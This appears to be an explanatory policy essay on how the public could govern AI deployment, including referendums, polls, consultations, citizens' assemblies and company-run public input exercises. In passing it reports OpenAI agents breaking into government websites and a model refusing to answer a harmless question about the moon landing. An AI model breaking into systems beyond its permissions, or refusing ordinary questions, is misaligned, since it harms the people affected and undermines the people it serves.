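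Bolt, writing in Townhall (2026), thinks voters would block useful technology. He argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing. He also says that few people can imagine products that don't exist yet, whereas companies that guess wrong lose customers. He adds that a vote can make a bad decision legitimate.

The data centre results give his prediction some support, since voters opposed the industry almost everywhere. But many measures applied only to very large sites or paused construction for a limited period, such as 180 days. The votes also took place where opponents had already organised, so they probably overstate how often Americans in general would vote no.

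Bolt's argument about markets works better for ordinary products than for superintelligence. Customers can punish a company for a bad chatbot by leaving, but if it lost control of a dangerous system, the harm would also reach people who never bought anything from the company. Bolt says democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches", which arguably includes deciding whether to build a machine that outperforms every human at most cognitive tasks.

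The wording of the question could also decide the result. Klaus and colleagues found that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no and keep things as they are. This habit would help AI companies if a ballot asked whether to *ban* superintelligence, but would help their opponents if the question were whether to *permit* it.

Brexit shows how much a yes-or-no vote can leave undecided. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union, but the ballot did not cover what should replace membership, and politicians fought over that for years. After a vote against recursive self-improvement, someone would similarly have to decide how much of AI research an AI may do before it counts as self-improvement. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum, so Lovely's proposal would need a new one, or separate votes in the states.

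### Who people want to decide

Polls can reach people who would never sign a petition or turn out to vote, but small changes in a question can change the answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, cite a 2023 survey of about 24,000 people in 21 countries by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Asked who should regulate AI, respondents preferred the companies that develop it, yet only 21 per cent said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

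These answers can be consistent, because people may think a company has a duty to control its own product and still doubt that it will. A lobbyist could quote the first result as support for self-regulation, and a campaigner could quote the second as opposition to it.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, but there is little agreement on whom to trust with the job. In one survey, Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less, and Rose thinks this was probably because Republicans controlled Washington. If so, their answers might change after an election.

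Asking people to choose between their own government and an international body would raise a similar problem, because an "international body" could be intergovernmental or supranational. Someone could easily support an intergovernmental body but oppose a supranational one. A useful poll would have to specify the body's powers and who would control AI without it.

Polls are more reliable when the question is familiar and concrete. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Heatmap survey found 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Three months later, 77 per cent of voters in the local ballot measures rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones. The two groups were different, so the match is partly luck, but people who told pollsters they disliked data centres evidently meant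 it. Polls about superintelligence are likely to be less reliable, because most people know far less about what living with it would be like.

### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

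The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives three main results:

- 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it.
- 73 per cent supported robust regulation.
- 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development.

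The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development. But some of the others may still want companies to build superintelligence quickly under some rules, and some may have had no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is a much better estimate of support for a pause, though it comes from a campaign group that was asking about its own proposal.

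The 64 per cent figure also concerns the Statement's condition about scientific consensus, not its condition about public buy-in. People who want to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe may support building it after that. Others might still refuse, for example because a perfectly controllable system could take their jobs. To measure buy-in, a pollster would have to ask whether people want superintelligence assuming it is safe, and repeat the question if scientists ever reach that consensus.

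The Statement does not set a threshold or specify whose agreement counts. A bare majority in one poll would be a poor basis for an irreversible decision, especially if the next poll might show the opposite result. Repeated polls with the same question, followed by a binding vote, would be more convincing. Even then, an American majority could not consent on behalf of the other people superintelligence would affect. Requiring a majority in every country would give each one a veto, while pooling votes worldwide would let large countries outvote small ones.

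Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". This description fits the scientific condition, but the buy-in condition goes further because it would let the public refuse a system that experts consider safe.

### Consultations in three countries

In a public consultation, a government publishes a plan or a list of questions and invites anyone to comment. Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations on AI, in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They looked at who responded, how officials publicised each consultation, and whether the government showed what it had done with the comments.

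| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with openly available weights | Safe and responsible AI | National plan for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| From individuals | 74% | 36% of public responses | 1% |
| From companies | 9% | 24% of public responses | 25% (private sector) |
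| From academia and research groups | 8% | 15% of public responses | 58% |
| Visible result | Report that did not show how comments influenced it | Point-by-point response and a temporary expert group | Final plan with little visible change |

The American consultation dealt directly with deployment by asking about the risks and benefits of letting anyone download a model. It drew about one response for every million Americans. The government announced it in a legal gazette and in speeches at Washington think tanks, and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Although three-quarters of the responses came from individuals, Aaronson and Moreno think most respondents were insiders who already had a stake in the debate. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, but because they chose to take part, it is unclear whether most Americans agreed.

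Colombia gave people nine days to comment on a draft plan from its science ministry. The ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Six days after comments closed, the ministry published the final plan, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan did not list any resulting changes.

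Australia made a much greater effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended, as well as taking written comments for two months. Public interest may have been unusually high because an inquiry was reporting at the time on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. The government's reply in January 2024 matched concerns to planned actions and addressed individual submissions, including an anonymous one. The government also set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024, to help design safeguards for AI.

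Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, which at least showed which comments it had acted on, though an expert group with a few months to run is a modest result. The criticism is stronger for the United States and Colombia. But a government can change its mind without saying why, so a missing explanation does not prove that officials ignored the comments, though it does leave the people who sent them unable to find out.

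The authors recommend that governments advertise consultations widely, provide background material that ordinary people can follow, and explain how they responded. Better publicity would bring in more people, but not necessarily a more representative group, and a company with a policy staff would still find it easier than a nurse to answer 52 sub-questions. None of these measures would oblige a government to act on the responses. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation.

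## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Anyone can answer a public consultation, so officials mostly hear from people who already care about the subject. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead pick participants by lottery, a method called sortition, and give them time to study a question before answering it. DemNext, which promotes these assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021.

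DemNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, argues on the Denizen podcast that a lottery also changes incentives. Members can't stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to fund or donors to please. This is an advantage on AI, since two political networks spent well over $100 million on the 2026 midterms. Lobbyists could still approach members directly, though, and would have more reason to if an assembly's decisions were binding.

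### From invitation to official response

Most assemblies follow roughly these steps. The examples come from Audrey Tang's account, in the speech archive SayIt, of a 2024 assembly in Taiwan on AI-generated scam adverts. Tang was the country's digital minister at the time.

1. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers.
2. A second lottery selects members from the people who volunteer. Organisers stratify this lottery, which means they set quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Taiwan selected 447 people.
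3. Members read briefing material and question experts.
4. They deliberate in small groups. In Taiwan they sat at online tables of ten, and members had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further.
5. They vote on the proposals, often with a threshold well above half.
6. The assembly publishes a report with its recommendations.
7. The government or other body that commissioned the assembly responds.

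Assemblies are often weakest at the last step, when institutions respond to their recommendations. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes a recurring complaint that these responses are opaque or never come. The Brussels regional parliament tries to prevent this by putting 15 of its own members in an assembly with 45 citizens. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes one such assembly, on the city's waste, and notes that elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the proposals. Politicians who helped to write a recommendation may find it harder to ignore, but they are practised speakers and could dominate the discussion.

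### The arithmetic of size

If a minority makes up a share *p* of a large population, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 5 per cent minority and a group of 100, this is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent.

However, a minority can be present in the assembly and still have very few members there. The assembly would include five members of the minority on average, but there is a 12 per cent chance that it would include two or fewer. Even with five, if the assembly splits into ten tables, at least half of the tables would have no member of the minority.

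Votes are much less precise. When the public is evenly split, 95 per cent of random groups of *n* people will vote within 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) of 50 per cent. For 100 people, this is about 10 percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 is weak evidence of which side has a majority in the country.

| Members | Chance of missing a 5% minority | Chance of missing a 1% minority | Margin on an evenly split question |
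|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | 64% | ±15 points |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | ±13 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | ±10 points |
| 447 | Almost zero | 1% | ±5 points |

Stratification ensures that an assembly has members from minority groups, but only groups defined by traits that organisers think to include. Reserving five of 100 seats for a group, for example, guarantees that its members will be present.

Balancing an assembly by a trait such as sex reduces the margin of error only slightly, unless the trait predicts people's opinions well. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men support a proposal. Balancing a group of 100 by sex reduces the margin from 9.8 points to 9.6. If 80 per cent of one party's voters and 20 per cent of an equally large rival's support the proposal, balancing by party reduces it to 7.8. An assembly on AI would therefore benefit from asking volunteers what they think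 of AI and balancing its membership by their answers.

Self-selection is a bigger problem because a larger assembly doesn't fix it. Courts can compel people to serve on a jury, but most people invited to an assembly decline or ignore the invitation. Suppose the public is evenly split on stricter AI rules, and supporters of the rules are twice as likely to accept. About two-thirds of the assembly will then be supporters, whether it has 100 members or 10,000. Quotas for age and region correct this only to the extent that age and region are related to views on AI. Paying members and covering their childcare help, mainly by bringing in people who would otherwise be too busy.

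Even a perfectly representative assembly stops resembling the public once the briefings begin, because its members know more than the rest of the public. Their vote is an estimate of what the public would think after the same briefings. A government can reasonably give that judgement weight, but it can't claim that most voters share it.

### What happened in Taiwan, Belgium and France

Taiwan's assembly is the best example of a government acting on such a group's advice about AI. Scammers had been using fake videos of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to cheat people out of millions of dollars. The 447 members made three main proposals:

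- Platforms should label adverts without a verified signature as probable scams.
- Platforms should be liable for people's losses from deepfake adverts they had not asked to see.
- The government should slow down traffic to services that refuse to comply.

Tang reports that 85 per cent of members agreed with the package, that a law passed with support from several parties, and that impersonation adverts on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94 per cent by 2025. With 447 members, a majority of 85 per cent is far outside the margin of error. But Taiwan's government already wanted to stop the scams, so its response doesn't show that it would have accepted advice it disliked. The proposals also regulated advertising platforms and did not restrict what AI developers could release.

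Belgium held a national panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. About 60 people drawn by lot met over three weekends and wrote advice for the EU. They wanted people to stay in control of AI systems and wanted more public education about them. EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, and no EU institution had to act on the panel's report.

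President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without a filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 its members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats Macron's assemblies as a sign that sortition doesn't deliver in practice. This seems unfair to the convention, which produced detailed proposals, but Macron's handling of them is a good reason to distrust a politician's promise to accept whatever an assembly decides.

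The essay's other criticism is that assemblies rely on disinterested individuals who come together only temporarily. Unlike a party or a union, an assembly normally disbands after it reports, so there may be nobody left to press the government to act.

An assembly's recommendations can carry more weight if a referendum follows. In Ireland, 99 citizens studied the options and recommended changes to the constitution's restrictions on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters approved repeal in a binding referendum in 2018. Holding the assembly first could also prevent a ballot as vague as Brexit's, because the members have time to work out what a "yes" would mean.

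### Which AI questions suit an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. An assembly is well suited to the first, deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. For example, it could tell the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers how much catastrophic risk the public would accept for faster medical research.

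Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into government websites, investigators needed specialist knowledge to work out quickly what had gone wrong. They might also have had to keep details of the weakness secret so that others couldn't exploit it.

Emergencies also require faster decisions than a group that meets over several weekends can make. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on subjects such as AI safety that could reconvene very quickly. But even a jury that met the same day would need time to understand the evidence. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance. It could decide, for instance, what evidence would justify suspending a model, and officials would then act within those limits.

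The fourth task Xiyue lists is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could have examined the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it would have needed to see the government's evidence, and officials may refuse to show secret material to people drawn by lot. Without that evidence, members would have to take the government's word on the main point in dispute.

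Ordinary people may still be able to judge technical risks. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards similar to those that scientists had recommended, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

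The city appointed the board's members rather than drawing lots, so the board is a precedent for lay judgement but not for sortition. The article credits the resulting rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. Clear rules may have helped, but so did having Harvard and MIT nearby. The board had an easier job than an AI assembly would, because it ruled on work in its own city.

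The question should also be narrow enough to answer. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants safe uses such as translation to keep accelerating, and wants computing power to go to them instead of to systems nobody understands. Assembly members who shared this view could not express it in a vote on whether to slow down AI as a whole.

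### A council to choose AI constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed an assembly with some financial power over AI companies. The People's AI Constitution Council, described in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would choose among constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude.

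The council would have 100 members, drawn at random to represent the country. They would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI, and would select three constitutions rather than write their own. AI companies, universities and non-profit research groups could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would assess the submissions and study how models trained on them behave. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

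Companies would have to train models on one of the three constitutions to qualify for federal contracts. They could give up the contracts instead, but Frazier expects few would refuse. He also thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

This would give the council more influence than most assemblies have, because ignoring it would cost a company money. But the pressure might be mild, because companies could submit their own constitutions and would need only one acceptable document among the three. A company could also do without the contracts, as Anthropic showed when it continued to release models after the Pentagon banned it in February 2026.

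CAISI's role is a more serious weakness. CAISI would help prepare the council's briefing, check the candidates and recommend when to revisit them, yet it answers to the president's commerce secretary. A president who wanted a particular constitution could pressure CAISI without speaking to a council member. Frazier wants experts from government and industry to compile the training material, so the companies would also help teach the people judging their documents. Giving critics of the industry an equal part in the briefing would help.

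The proposal also covers only part of deployment. A constitution can require a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't determine when a company should release the model or who should have access to it. A company could adopt an approved constitution and still release a model before testing it properly.

### An assembly for the whole world

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people from every part of the world to deliberate on AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Tang and Landemore (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They think a slowdown needs a witness that rival countries can all trust, as well as inspectors to check what the companies are doing.

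The fullest plan comes from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier. It has three stages because she fears there may not be time for a full assembly:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This produces a draft global constitution for AI within months.
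2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the UN would convene, can then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative group and that AI models may distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in an 88-country survey. Weinberg adds that AI summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 people out of 10,000 raise a concern about one neighbourhood, a summary may fold it into a vague category or leave it out.

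The assembly could reach its own conclusions, but it also could not exist without some of the institutions from which Landemore and Tang want it to be independent. Companies would run the first stage, and governments would provide money and official standing for the last. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wrote that authority to start the process should come from the UN, whose members are governments.

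Size is a much harder problem for a global assembly. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a random group of 100 people would include about four. Belgium, with about 12 million people, would have an 86 per cent chance of having no member, and the assembly would need about 700 members to include one Belgian on average. Even if a new assembly of 1,000 people met every year for 60 years, the average adult would have about a one in 100,000 chance of ever taking part. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang discussed this difficulty with Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and recommended local forums alongside the global one.

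A small trial took place in 2021, when a Global Assembly of 100 people met online to discuss climate change. It sent a declaration to the COP26 climate conference, which didn't have to act on it. Democracy Without Borders reported plans to launch a permanent version at a UN summit in September 2024. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were still setting up this Global Citizens' Assembly in March 2025, and that its first subject would again be climate change.

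A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It is targeting the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI without making binding rules. The campaign released a white paper in July 2026, followed by recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington.

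Connected by Data, a British non-profit, acts as the campaign's interim secretariat. Two years earlier, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several possible forms of global deliberation. In one, partners would hold local discussions within a common framework, and organisers would combine the findings in a global report. This would reach more people than a single assembly and wouldn't require anyone to travel. But whoever combined the findings would have a lot of power over what the report presented as global opinion.

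In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz doubts that global bodies are the best place to start. She argues that they mostly produce vague, non-binding principles, while local governments can test rules and adapt them quickly. A local approach works for a city deciding whether its schools should use facial recognition but, like the local votes on data centres, it would give residents little say over frontier models.

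### Who would authorise it, and who could remove it?

The UN General Assembly could authorise a global assembly by majority vote, with one vote for each state. Governments would then have approved the process, although some might have voted against it. Companies or charitable foundations could set one up faster, but no voter would have agreed to it even indirectly, and it would be hard to convince people that an assembly funded by AI companies was impartial.

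According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that OpenAI replace its appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or add the assembly to the existing board. This could give people chosen by lot direct power over deployment, since a board can stop its company from releasing a model. But that power would come from OpenAI's own governing documents and would cover only OpenAI.

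Voters could not remove the members of a global assembly or punish them for a bad decision, though a bad member would leave when the assembly ended. The organisers matter more because they would stay, and they would write the questions, choose the experts and hire the facilitators. The 2023 proposal would put former assembly members on the governing body, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. This would spread control more widely, but the assembly's founding rules would still need to specify who could dismiss that body.

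Whether an assembly like this would reduce national control depends mainly on how binding its decisions are. If it only gave advice, a government could reject its recommendations and voters would lose nothing. They might gain some influence by using the recommendations to criticise their own government.

A binding assembly would worsen the loss of control by bypassing governments, the only participants that national voters can hold to account. In the European Union, other governments can outvote a member state, but that state's government takes part in the decision and its voters can remove it afterwards. A global assembly of 100 would include about four Americans, whom US voters hadn't chosen and couldn't replace.

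Landemore's constitution would fall somewhere in between. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. Yet she expects countries that refuse to take part to face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. Other governments and companies would have to impose these penalties, so a country could be pressured to follow rules it had never accepted. The pressure would be uneven, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and the United States would have little to fear from losing access to them.

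The best argument for bypassing governments is that some people can't vote theirs out. About 17 of every 100 assembly members would come from China, and a lottery could give them a say in AI that elections don't. But they would need to speak freely, and their government could interfere with recruitment or punish them when they got home. If Washington suspected this, the assembly would no longer be the trusted witness that Landemore and Tang want.

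A national assembly could avoid most of these problems. A country could convene one before its parliament voted on an AI treaty and ask it which powers, if any, the public would be willing to share. The parliament would still make the decision, and voters could still remove the legislators who made it.

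## Public input run by AI companies

Several AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Unlike any citizens' assembly so far, these companies can change the models directly, so they can act on the answers without waiting for a parliament. But they also choose the questions, pick the participants and decide what to do with the results.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to shape technology. They wanted to know what would happen if ordinary Americans, instead of Anthropic's employees, supplied the principles in Claude's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account.

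The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which their survey company's tools did not cover. They turned away people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused and written off-topic statements. This excluded much of the public, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

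Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that one of the statements moderators rejected said people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. Access is a deployment decision, so at least one participant tried to address deployment. The moderators had a practical reason to reject the statement, because a constitution can't control who opens an account.

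### How Polis ranks statements

Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they voted. In this experiment it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid responses. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' results to give the statement a score between 0 and 1. The extra 1 and 2 prevent extreme scores when few people have voted. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and that member agreed, the group's result is 2/3 instead of 1.

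Suppose there is a group of 100 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 100 | Group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 agree: 91/102 = 0.89 | 5 agree: 6/22 = 0.27 | 95 of 120 (79%) | 0.24 |
| Statement Y | 60 agree: 61/102 = 0.60 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.68 | 74 of 120 (62%) | 0.41 |

Although X has more support overall, Y ranks higher because most of the small group rejected X. This protects minorities, but it also gives their members more weight. One more agreement from the small group would raise Y's score by 0.027, compared with 0.007 for one more from the large group.

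Neither statement would have made it into the public constitution. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups, or with unanimous agreement in one and at least 72 per cent in the other.

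*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The objection is only partly fair, because a bare majority was not enough to pass a principle. But Polis protects only the groups it detects, so a small minority spread across both groups could easily have lost every vote. People outside the United States could not vote.

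The high threshold also kept out the most divisive questions. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first. Neither statement passed, so the constitution did not settle which should come first. It also did not rank the principles that did pass, which left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

### What the public's model did differently

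About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. During this training, another AI model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. They then tested both models:

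| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. A gap of 22 points means human raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

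The two models answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer questions from political opinion surveys more often, so its answers were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. This isn't necessarily a failure, because participants had asked for an impartial AI rather than one that shared their opinions.

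These tests did not measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Without such a test, participants can't know how much of what they asked for ended up in the model.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It did not adopt the public constitution as a whole. The participants therefore had some influence, but not much, given that they had agreed on 95 ideas.

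### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in democratic ways of governing how AI behaves, as its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* explains. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to run them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the teams found that public opinion shifted often, that it was hard to recruit participants without bias, and that polarising issues were difficult to resolve. The same survey concludes that companies have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

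Meta ran a community forum on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered a survey, discussed the issues in small groups, questioned experts and answered the survey again. Most found it acceptable for chatbots to seem human and use past conversations, as long as users knew. Meta was already building humanlike chatbots, so the forum was a poor test of whether it would follow advice it disliked.

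In 2025, OpenAI asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself.

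OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the model had learned from data on human preferences and could have used those preferences to fill gaps in the rules. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

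Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check that the proposals reflected what they meant. The company's main decisions, as OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises them, were:

- **Political content for a broad audience:** OpenAI clarified that models may write it about any topic, including a specific politician or party, as long as it isn't manipulative in certain ways.
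- **Political content tailored to particular people:** Many participants wanted models to do more of this. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.
- **Erotica for consenting adults:** A large share of participants supported it. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI accepted one change, which mostly clarified an existing rule, and rejected or postponed the others, which would have given users something new. This fits the company's description of the process, in which more fundamental rules are less likely to change.

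OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can look for gaps between what people wanted and what models do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a further dataset from the study in *CoVal* (January 2026), with about 15,000 criteria for good responses to 986 prompts. Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context.

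Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. They asked 982 people to rank new responses, and these people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict people's preferences better than chance but are often wrong about an individual. Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, so publishing them did not commit the company to anything.

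### Letting an AI agent speak for you

Few people have time to join many consultations. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could take part for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities:

1. The participant discussed the budget directly with four AI agents that played other people.
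2. An agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
3. A single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having their own agent better than relying on a single AI. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on satisfaction, and 82 per cent on fairness. But the direct discussion included only one human, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a real citizens' assembly.

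The agents could also give some people more influence than others. In 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people, the researchers measured how close the final budget was to what each person wanted. To calculate each person's score, they added up the differences between the two budgets for each priority, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the differences would add up to 40 and the score would be 80.

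People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than four other companies' models. A government or company using this system would need to give everyone the same model and similar instructions, or people with better agents would have an advantage.

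Anthis and colleagues first asked the agents to write policies in words, but the agents agreed almost immediately. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another, which made disagreements harder to avoid. Surveys of real people may have the same problem. In Anthropic's experiment, opinion on a typical statement was about as lopsided as an 87 to 13 vote, and Huang and colleagues concluded that participants largely agreed on how AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), however, argues that a single model for everyone rests on an "illusion of consensus". Both can be right, because nearly everyone wants AI to be honest and helpful, but people may disagree when those goals conflict. A consultation that never asks about trade-offs will make the public look more united than it is.

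### Measuring public control

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2025, grades how much power a process gives the public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes its levels as ranging from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta exercises belong near the bottom, because the companies could reject any result. They would rank higher if the companies promised to adopt the results, and higher still if the public chose the questions. But power over a trivial decision is worth little, so a binding vote on how friendly a chatbot sounds would matter less than serious advice on whether to release it.

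Bachmann and colleagues focus on which decisions the public could make. They identify several points in an AI system's development where people could have a say:

- **Authorisation:** whether anyone should build and deploy AI for a particular purpose at all.
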